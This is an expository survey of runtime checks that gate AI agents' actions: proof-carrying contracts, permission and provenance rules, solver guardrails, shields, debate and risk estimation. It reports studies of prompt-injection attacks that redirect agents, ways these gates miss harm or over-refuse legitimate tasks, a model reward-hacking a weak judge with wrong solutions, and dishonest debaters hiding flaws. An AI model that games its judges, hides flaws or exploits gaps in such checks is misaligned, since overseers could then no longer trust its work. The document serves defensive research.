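Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the situation may change before the action runs. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents built on language models. For example, somebody might change a file after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. They built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks and tried three countermeasures: rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools. Together, these reduced the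 share of executed runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

The gap can be very short. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that use a web browser, where the page may change after the agent chooses what to click but before it clicks, so the same click can do something different. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), attackers could exploit this in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

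One way to close the gap is to prevent any change between the check and the action. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) does this when an agent asks to edit its own workflow, for instance by copying it or going back to an earlier point. A trusted program works out which tool calls the edited workflow may make. Then, in a single indivisible transaction, it rechecks the result and puts the new rules into force. This works well for records that the trusted program controls, but a parent can't stop hotels and consulates from changing theirs while a checker runs.

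Ciliberto and colleagues instead ask the child to prove that the action will still be safe after a certain amount of change. Let Rₙ(s, s′) mean that the contract can get from s to s′ in at most n of the gate's control steps, according to the model of those steps. The delayed obligation is

Obl(a, v, n) = ∀s ∀s′ ((View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ Rₙ(s, s′)) → Adm(a, s′))

The action must be admissible in every state the contract could have reached by the time the action starts. When n = 0, this is the ordinary obligation. The model of a control step includes outside changes that may occur during the step, so the child must allow for those too.

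In the travel case, only the child's own calls add to the total, so a proof that a booking fits the budget works for any n. It is different if costs rise by themselves. One of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples is a company that lets an agent run computing jobs in the cloud within a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the running jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 10 minutes. The constraint has to keep 20 euros in reserve for the shutdown:

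bill + 2 × 10 ≤ 1,000

Suppose also that each control step waits five minutes, which can add 10 euros to the bill. The child sees a bill of 800 euros and wants to make an immediate purchase for 100. After n control steps the bill may have reached 800 + 10n, so the child must prove

800 + 10n + 100 + 20 ≤ 1,000

This is true for n up to 8, so the child has 40 minutes to find its proof and get it checked. If it asks for more time, the obligation is false, and if it asks for less, it may miss its own deadline.

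A little time also passes between steps while the gate reads the state and starts the next routine. This usually takes microseconds, and the basic version of the framework treats it as zero. Ciliberto and colleagues show that one can instead set an upper limit on this time and add whatever might happen during it to the preceding step's action model.

### Why C always holds

The main theorem says that C holds at every instant from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the child submits. This includes the time while actions are under way. It rests on four assumptions:

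- The checker accepts a proof only if the obligation is true.
- The action models include every state that the real actions and control steps can reach.
- The gate's control steps can start the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and they preserve C from then on.
- The gate follows the procedure described above.

The proof is an induction over the steps that the gate carries out, each of which is either a control step or a call.

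The contract starts inactive because nobody has observed the state when the parties sign it, so assuming that C holds would be unsafe. By the third assumption, a control step can activate the contract only in a state that satisfies C.

Suppose C holds when a control step begins. C then holds in every state the step's model allows, by the third assumption. The real state is always one of these, by the second assumption, so C holds in the real state throughout the step.

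**A call.** Suppose C has held up to the moment a call begins in state s. Let s₀ be the state behind the view the child relied on. C(s₀) holds, and the gate has taken at most n control steps since s₀, so Rₙ(s₀, s) also holds. The checker has accepted a proof of Obl(a, v, n), so the obligation is true by the first assumption, and the action is therefore admissible in s. This means every state the model allows satisfies C, and by the second assumption, so does every state the call actually passes through.

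Each step thus leaves C true for the next one. If a call never returns, C still holds for as long as it runs.

None of the four assumptions is about the child's motives, but the second has to hold while the child is running. If the child could move money or edit the gate's records without going through the gate, the action models would have to account for that during every action, and probably no action would be admissible. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore run the child in a sandbox, where it can affect the contract's resources only by submitting requests. Because of this isolation, someone who has justified the action models once doesn't have to justify them again for each new child.

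The theorem applies to the state as the contract describes it. A second theorem extends the result to the real world, provided that the description stays accurate and C is strong enough to imply the protection the parties wanted.

### Choosing a constraint that the gate can keep

The third assumption limits what the parent can choose as C. From every state that satisfies C, the gate's own control steps must be able to keep C true without help from the child. "The car has not hit the wall" doesn't meet this requirement. A car 10 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second hasn't hit it, but if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop.

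A better constraint is that the car always has room to stop, which with these brakes means at least v²/10 metres at speed v. The child may then propose any action that leaves enough room, and the gate can brake if no acceptable proposal arrives in time. The 20 euros set aside for shutting down the cloud jobs serve the same purpose. Suppose the bill is 750 euros and the child wants to start jobs that would raise the cost to 30 euros a minute. The reserve would have to grow to 300 euros, and 750 + 300 is more than 1,000, so the gate would refuse the jobs before they cost anything.

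With this kind of constraint, the child never has to prove anything about the distant future. If an action preserves C, the gate can keep C true afterwards, even if the child submits nothing else.

### No safe rule could allow more

Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that their obligation is no stricter than it has to be. Any safe rule that decides from the view and the allowance whether an action may run can allow the action only if it is admissible in every state the contract might be in by the time it runs. The obligation is exactly this condition, so it is true for every action that a safe rule allows.

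A simpler rule can easily be stricter than necessary. A limit of 600 euros a night, fees included, would protect the 2,000-euro travel budget, since three nights would cost at most 1,800. But it would refuse a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900. With proofs, the child can justify all three bookings because the running total never exceeds the budget.

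The result compares rules that use the same action models and the same view. A more precise model or a more informative view could allow more actions. The result also concerns which obligations are true, but the child still has to find the proofs.

### How a contract ends

The family wants a finished trip as well as a respected budget. A further theorem says that a contract in the standard form ends in at most one of three ways:

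- It never starts, because something it needs isn't in place, such as the money in escrow. The child then can't make any calls.
- It settles, after the child has proved that the goal holds.
- It terminates, after a control step has found a reason to stop, such as a refused visa or an approaching deadline. The family then gets its 300 euros back.

Once the checker has accepted a proof of the goal within the allowance, the gate starts the payment without asking the family. Requiring a proof protects the family from paying too early, and paying automatically protects the agency from a client that refuses to pay for completed work. However, the family can't object if the trip meets the written goal but is useless for some other reason. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates and destinations match.

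The travel contract has a deadline 30 days after signing, and the standard form includes this deadline in C. The gate's control steps therefore have to begin closing the contract while there is still time. The theorems guarantee that settlement or termination begins by the deadline, but not that the child will have arranged the trip.

### What has been built so far

Ciliberto and colleagues have mechanised the framework in Lean 4, so a computer has checked the formal definitions and the proofs of the results. They have also published the gate's code. The framework covers one agent under one contract. They leave multiple agents that share resources, and agents that subcontract their work, to a second paper.

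The framework's developers haven't yet evaluated how well it works in practice. They say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people intended, whether agents find the proofs in time, and how much overhead the framework adds compared with other safeguards. It should also report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals.

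## Checks that the parent computes for itself

Ciliberto and colleagues have the child find each proof, but for many actions the parent doesn't need one. A short program can check whether a payment is below a limit or whether an address is on a list. The child then only has to name the action, and the gate computes the verdict without waiting for a proof. But the parent can enforce only conditions that its own program can settle in a reasonable time, and somebody on the parent's side has to write them.

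### Permission rules

A permission rule describes which actions may run, usually by tool and input. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, develop such rules for agents that test a client's website for security flaws. An agent of this kind must be free to probe the client's site but unable to touch anyone else's. In their example, it may contact only the client's own subdomains, use only the two kinds of web request that normally just read (GET and HEAD), make at most 10,000 requests, and report its findings only to one dashboard. Before each effect, the gate checks five conditions:

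1. The target is in scope.
2. The effect is of an allowed kind.
3. The effect is not of a forbidden kind.
4. Its cost, added to the cost of everything that has already run, is within every budget.
5. Any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient.

If the client's site redirects the agent to another company's domain, the first condition fails and the gate blocks the request.

David and colleagues prove by induction that the effects the gate lets through satisfy the contract for any finite sequence of proposals. Their proof is much like that of Ciliberto and colleagues, and they checked it in Lean. It applies to a real system only if every effect reaches the gate, correctly described, before it happens. They report no measurements of how well agents work under such contracts.

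Two parties can combine their contracts by keeping only what both allow and taking the smaller of the two budgets. This works only if both contracts measure resource use in the same way. If the client limits the number of requests and the security firm limits the number of bytes, the combined contract keeps the client's limit and drops the security firm's without warning. David and colleagues therefore require both contracts to track the same resources.

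A fixed set of rules that permits every task will be too loose for most of them. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. The revisions are risky because this model reads the same untrusted emails and web pages as the agent. So before new rules replace old ones, a solver looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. (A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, or shows that there are none.) The new rules take effect at once if no such call exists, and need approval otherwise.

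Suppose the current rules let the travel agent book rooms at up to 900 euros. A new limit of 700 euros takes effect automatically, but a limit of 950 needs approval because it would allow bookings that the current rules forbid, such as a room at 920. The set of permitted calls can therefore grow only with approval, even if somebody has completely misled the model that writes the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and they report that the agents remained useful on both. However, they ran these tests with an approver that accepted every request for looser rules, to represent a careless user. The guarantee about growth therefore did not affect the results,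 which came from the quality of the rules the model wrote. The first set of rules, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, alone reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A more careful user would have had to review 6% of the updates.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver can show that new rules are no looser than the old ones, but not that the old ones were right.

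### Rules about where information came from

The same call can be harmless or harmful depending on what led to it. The travel agent may email an outsider a summary of a public brochure, but not a summary of the family's passport.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. The plan comes first, so an email the agent reads later can supply a value, such as a flight time, but can't add a step that sends the passport somewhere. The email could still supply a wrong value, so the parent also needs rules about which sources may supply which values.

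Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE that can apply such rules. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A policy is a set of rules about this graph, such as:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
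- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Block any action that sends something to an outsider, is tainted and carries a secret.

Palumbo and colleagues write the rules in Datalog, a database language in which every query over a finite set of facts ends with a definite answer, so the gate always returns a verdict. The gate blocks every action that the rules deny, provided that every relevant action goes through it and the graph is accurate. A secret could leak if the graph is missing an arrow, whereas extra arrows only cause extra refusals.

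With language models, the graph has many arrows because each new message may depend on everything the model has read so far. Palumbo and colleagues tried an information-flow policy from an earlier system, FIDES. The policy blocks every consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context, so in the travel case, an agent that had read a hotel's reviews could no longer book a room anywhere. They also wrote a provenance policy that checks the origin of each input to an action. Under this policy, an agent that has read untrusted text can still pay an account that the user named, but not one that appears only in that text.

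### What the rules cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two policies on AgentDojo, using 97 tasks without an attack and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. In every run in the table, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The tool filter is a simpler defence in which a language model chooses in advance which tools the task needs.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Mean time per run |
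|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but under the information-flow policy the agent also failed more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. In the 485 runs without an attack, the provenance policy refused at least one action in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. The information-flow policy did so in 287 runs, and the agent completed only 10. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since an agent can propose a wrong action without being attacked. But task completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5% under the provenance policy, which suggests that many refusals blocked something the task needed.

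The check itself takes very little time. In a separate test with 32 agents working at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Part of the longer running time comes from extra exchanges with the language model after a refusal.

Refusals can also help an agent finish its task. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written rules of two simulated customer-service desks into Datalog and tested three language models with and without the gate. On airline tasks, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with the gate, although one model did slightly worse. On retail tasks, it rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. The airline rules described how to do the job correctly, so the gate probably often blocked mistakes that would have made the task fail.

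Task success doesn't measure everything the gate prevents. In 17 retail trials without the gate, the agent looked up products before confirming the customer's identity, which the shop's rules forbid. Thirteen of those trials still received full marks.

We can't rank Progent against FORGE from these numbers. Both studies tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but without a defence the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time in one study and 25.2% in the other. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current agents may complete more tasks under the same rules.

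### Permission and safety

An action can satisfy every rule and still do harm. In a few of Palumbo and colleagues' runs with an attack and no reminder, the provenance policy allowed a reservation at the most expensive hotel in Paris for a user who had set a price limit. The user had asked for a hotel on those dates, and the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, but no rule compared its price with the limit. In other runs, the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's hotel. The gate couldn't block this because it checked only tool calls.

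David and colleagues' example has a similar gap. The gate is given the site and method of each request, but not the page. A GET request should only read data, but on a badly built site, opening a particular link may delete a customer's record, and the contract would permit that request.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) explicitly separates permission from safety. It specifies when an action may receive a grant, which is authority to run that exact action once. The action must fit a trusted record of the user's intent and satisfy two levels of policy, the lower of which can't weaken the upper. All required evidence must also count as valid. If the action or the relevant conditions change, the earlier decision no longer applies. In a small test with simulated transfers, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100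 trials.

None of this establishes that the record of intent is right, that the evidence is true, or that the outcome will be good. If the system classifies a forged invoice as valid, a payment of 5,000 euros to the forger can still receive a valid grant.

The word "proof" can obscure this difference. Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) uses it to mean recorded evidence rather than a derivation in a formal theory. Such a record might show who approved a payment and when, without showing that the payment was harmless.

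Permission rules guarantee safety only if their author foresees every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that everyone agrees a car crash is unsafe, but listing all the situations in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to one is much harder. Alternatively, the parent's program can work out what each action would do.

### One safe outcome or every outcome

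A solver can do this for simple actions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, propose a framework called executable Proof-Constrained Action. Despite the name, the child doesn't have to prove anything. It submits an action in a fixed format, and the gate translates the action into a formula and gives the solver

current state ∧ action ∧ safety rules

If some assignment of values makes the whole formula true, the action runs. If none does, the gate blocks it.

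In the main test, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day. Suppose it has already transferred 350 and now proposes another 250. The formula requires 350 + 250 ≤ 500, which is false, so the gate blocks the transfer. A gate that checked each transfer separately would have allowed both.

When some values are unknown, however, this check is weaker than it looks. Take the family that has committed 900 euros out of 2,000 and wants a room at 1,050 euros, with a fee f of anything from 0 to 52.50 euros. The parent could give the solver either of these problems:

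- **Find a safe outcome.** Is there a possible fee for which 900 + 1,050 + f ≤ 2,000? There is, for example f = 0.
- **Find an unsafe outcome.** Is there a possible fee for which 900 + 1,050 + f > 2,000? There is, for example f = 52.50.

A gate that runs the action whenever it finds a safe outcome would allow this booking, and the family might pay 2,002.50 euros. To rule out every unsafe outcome, the gate must search for one and run the action only if the solver establishes that none exists. When Progent compares old and new rules, its solver likewise looks for a call that would break the guarantee. The gate must also confirm that the action model allows at least one outcome, as Ciliberto and colleagues do.

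Wu and colleagues' framework checks whether an action can have a safe outcome. Their safety theorem can still hold because they assume that each action has exactly one result in each state, so if that result is safe, there is no other outcome to rule out. In the transfer test, the running total, the limit and the amount are all known numbers, so checking for a safe outcome gives the same verdict as checking that no outcome is unsafe. The guarantee would fail if somebody added a tool with an uncertain fee and kept the same check.

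Leaving something out of the action model can cause the same problem. In the transfer test, only an agent with a privilege level of at least 10 may change the daily limit, and the agent's level is 1. The paper's formal description of a limit change gives the new limit and keeps the running total, but doesn't state that the privilege level stays the same. Read literally, the description lets the solver set the level to 10 and approve the change. The paper's proof and program both use the actual level, so the test isn't affected. If the gate had looked for an unsafe outcome instead, the omission would have led to a refusal.

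The tests used only 90 sequences, of which 60 were attempts to get round the limit and 30 were legitimate payments. With five language models as the agent, the gate blocked every violation and no legitimate payment. (A sixth model produced no valid runs.) These results are weak evidence about false refusals in general, because a gate that wrongly refused one ordinary request in twenty would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing thirty in a row. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark.

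The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, and 99% of its decisions took less than 2.3 milliseconds. A language model acting as a judge took about 15 seconds on average. This comparison favors the solver because its time excludes putting the action into the required format, while the judge's time includes generating a whole answer. The formulas also contained only a few sums and comparisons, and a solver may take much longer on harder ones. The gate should refuse the action if the solver runs out of time.

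Wu and colleagues add one case study, in a simulated company network. The agent read confidential data but never got it out, because the rules barred any session that had read such data from using the public internet, even for something harmless like looking up a train time.

### Dead ends

In that network, refusing every further request was inconvenient but safe, because the data stayed where it was. Permission rules usually rely on refusal being safe. That assumption fails for a car, which keeps moving when the gate blocks an action.

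Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can slow down by at most 6 metres per second every second. It needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If a wall stands 60 metres ahead and the car has no room to steer round it, the car is in a dead end, a state that is still safe but from which no action can prevent the harm. Even with full braking, it will hit the wall in about 2.8 seconds, at 13 metres per second.

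A gate that checks only whether the next second is safe will notice the problem too late:

| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance covered in the next second under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 30 m/s | 27 m |
| 1 s | 33 m | 24 m/s | 21 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 18 m/s | 15 m |

The gate can approve braking at 0 and 1 seconds because the car will still be clear of the wall a second later. At 2 seconds, it can't approve any action. To prevent this, the gate has to check more than one second ahead. Requiring every outcome to be safe, rather than just one, makes no difference here because full braking has only one outcome in each state.

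### Shields

A shield is a gate that uses a model of the environment to keep an agent out of dead ends. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 to correct a system's outputs while changing them as little as possible. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

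The parent's program can find the dead ends by working backwards. Let W₀ be the set of all safe states. In each round, the program keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead to another state in the set:

Wₙ₊₁ = all states s in Wₙ for which there is an action a such that every outcome of a in s is in Wₙ

For the car, the first round removes the state "12 metres away at 18 metres per second", because even full braking leads to a crash within a second. The second round removes "33 metres at 24 metres per second", because even full braking leads to the state removed in the first round. The third round removes "60 metres at 30 metres per second".

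If the model has finitely many states, the program eventually reaches a round that removes nothing. The remaining set, W, contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. For this example, those are the states in which a car moving at speed v is at least v²/12 metres from the wall.

The shield permits an action only if all its outcomes are in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so the shield never has to refuse everything. W is therefore an invariant that the gate can keep without the child's help, as Ciliberto and colleagues require, but here a program rather than a person finds it.

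Suppose the car is 110 metres from the wall, travelling at 30 metres per second, and the child proposes to hold that speed for a second. This would leave 80 metres, and the car needs 75 to stop, so the shield permits it. A second later, with the wall 80 metres away, the child makes the same proposal. This would leave only 50 metres, so the shield brakes instead. After a second of braking, the car is 53 metres from the wall at 24 metres per second and needs 48 metres to stop.

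Once the program has computed W, each decision can be very quick, and for the car it takes a single comparison. Zhou and colleagues' gate for energy systems, a more recent design, relies on the assumption that a trusted solver can always find a permissible action. A shield doesn't need this as a separate assumption, because the backward computation has already removed the states where it would be false.

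The guarantee still depends on the model. If the road is wet and the car can slow down by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 112.5 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A shield computed for a dry road would let the car get within 80 metres, and the car would crash. The parent could use a model that allows for any braking strength between the wet-road and dry-road values. The shield would then keep at least 112.5 metres clear at that speed even on dry roads, and would refuse many harmless actions.

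The computation also becomes much harder as the model grows. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, far too many to check one by one, although programs can sometimes handle large groups of states together. The larger problem for most AI agents is that nobody has a suitable model to start from. We can use physics to predict how far a car will travel in the next second, but we have no comparable model of how people will react to an email.

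## Checks when no formal proof can be written

Suppose the hotel has double-booked the family's room, and the travel agent proposes to send the manager a two-page complaint. The gate can confirm that the address is right and the passport isn't attached, but it can't confirm that the manager won't take offence and cancel the reservation. Without a model of the manager's reactions, the child can't state that last claim as a theorem to prove.

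The parent could refuse every action that can't be formally proven safe, but it would lose much of the benefit of using the child. Otherwise, it has to accept weaker evidence and some chance of approving a harmful action.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier puts questions to a strong prover and chooses some of them at random. Suppose the child claims that two graphs with 20 points each are really different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. A plain written proof would go through about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings. The parent can do this instead:

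1. Secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Rename its points at random and send the result to the child.
3. Ask the child which graph it came from.
4. Repeat this 20 times, and accept the claim only if the child is right every time.

If the graphs are different, a capable child can always tell which one it received. If they are the same up to renaming, the graph it receives contains no information about the coin, so it can only guess, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 rounds. The parent never has to compare the graphs itself, but it must keep its coin tosses secret, because a child that could see them would pass every time.

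*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the two requirements for a verifier. Completeness means that some honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false claim with probability greater than s, the soundness error, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's program.

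A small s means that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, but not that an accepted claim is probably true. If the child makes only false claims, every claim the verifier accepts is false.

### Models that prove their answers

A model that scores 90% on an algebra benchmark may still be wrong about the question you ask it. Amit and colleagues therefore train self-proving models, which give an answer and then try to convince a verifier that it is correct. People write the verifier and prove that its soundness error, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, is small. This guarantee holds for each question separately, even though the model's success rate is an average over many questions.

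They tested the idea with a small language model of 6.3 million parameters that computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof was the pair of integers that the extended Euclidean algorithm produces. The table gives the results on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
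| Answers with proofs, then rewards for passing the check | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model gave a wrong answer for 1.4% of the pairs. The verifier rejects all of these answers, because its soundness error for this task is zero. It rejects another 2.6%, where the answer was right but the model failed to prove it. Without the intermediate steps, the verifier would have rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

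The verifier in this experiment received one message and asked no questions, so the results show that a model can learn to supply proofs, but not how well it would do under questioning. Each model also learned only one task, with a verifier written for that task. The method requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which doesn't exist for the complaint to the hotel manager.

### Claims that depend on human judgement

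*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends interactive proofs to computations that consult an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't inspect. The oracle could be a person. Suppose the child has negotiated a rental contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that all of them are acceptable. A lawyer could judge any single clause, but the family can afford to have only 90 checked.

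If one clause is bad, 90 random checks will find it only 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no interactive proof can efficiently handle every computation of this kind, because the result may depend on every answer the oracle gives. They show that an efficient interactive proof is possible if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If the child has to lie about more than 5% of the answers to change the result, the chance that 90 random checks miss every lie is less than 1%. The rest of their protocol makes the child prove that it combined the answers correctly.

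They suggest that one could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a lawyer's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help much against a lie about one clause of the contract, because the lie would still involve only a tiny fraction of the answers. Safety claims are often fragile in this way, since one bad clause can be enough to do harm.

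### Debate

Another way to find the bad clause is to reward an AI system for pointing it out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Here the judge is the lawyer. One system argues that the contract is acceptable, the other points to clause 412, and the lawyer reads only that clause. If the dispute is about something larger, the debaters can break it into smaller claims until one is simple enough to judge.

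Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Even then, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a flaw so well that nobody can find it, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent can tell that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one.

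Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. It becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
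3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. At the last level, a person judges the claim that remains, and the prover gains or loses according to that judgement.

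In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. If the prover divides one of these ranges into ten parts, the estimator can give each part a 1% chance. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, so it gains almost nothing from the argument.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The theorem shows that an honest prover can earn at least a certain expected payoff against any estimator, provided that it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the expected payoff lower, using a limited number of calls to the prover's own abilities. This second result doesn't require stability. However, the proof constructs that estimator using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find a good estimator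 some other way.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A claim that fails if any of its ten parts fails, such as "every clause is acceptable" for a text of ten clauses, has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With six levels and ten subclaims at each split, there are a million final pieces. If ρ is 4 throughout, a useful signal requires on the order of 4,000 debates. If ρ is 10, it requires on the order of a million, as many as there are final pieces.

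The bound on the estimator's size also grows steeply with the number of subclaims, q. It includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by at least eight, so a practical debate could split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

The guarantee is also an average. If training reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes, the prover answers nearly all questions of the kind it trained on correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question. A family that has watched the prover win one debate about one contract therefore has no bound on the chance that this contract is bad. (Their version of July 2026 also corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the way they had defined stability.)

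### Tests of debate

Later experiments have tried simpler kinds of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, lowering the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

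*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. This worked only when the critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

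People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

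This is encouraging for training, where a judge only has to be right often enough to push a model in a good direction. It isn't enough for a gate, because the human judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after the debate.

### Estimating the risk of one action

For the complaint to the manager, the parent could instead estimate the probability of harm and refuse if it is too high. The estimate depends on a theory of how the manager behaves, and the parent doesn't know which theory is right. Suppose it has three:

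| The manager is | Probability, given the evidence so far | Chance that the complaint loses the room |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Busy | 0.25 | 1% |
| Vindictive | 0.05 | 30% |

The weighted average is 1.8%, so a gate with a 2% limit would allow the complaint to be sent. But if the manager is vindictive, the real risk is 30%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

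The check ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. With α = 0.1, the vindictive manager theory is dropped because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. The highest remaining estimate is 1%, so the gate sends the complaint. With α = 0.02, the theory stays and the gate refuses to send it.

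Let p be the probability the parent assigned to the true theory before seeing any evidence. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. This guarantee covers every action at every time, so δ doesn't grow with the number of actions.

The true theory has to be on the parent's list, and someone has to calculate the probabilities. Neither is realistic for a hotel manager, let alone for the whole world. The condition on α is also demanding. If the parent starts with a million equally likely theories and wants δ to be 5%, α must be below 0.00000005. Any theory that keeps at least one twenty-millionth of the total probability can then block the action.

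In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, so profit conflicted with safety. With small values of α, the gate blocked almost every choice, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the gate seldom blocked a choice and explosions were frequent. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so a 95% guarantee would have needed α below about 0.00005. They leave open how to limit the gate's excess caution and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

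*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which a neural network learns to estimate such probabilities. The gate compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it does not, which is useful when doing nothing is also risky. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how this could work for a software patch. Depending on the predicted benefits, harms and uncertainty, the gate would install the patch, ask for more checks or human approval, or use a safer fallback.

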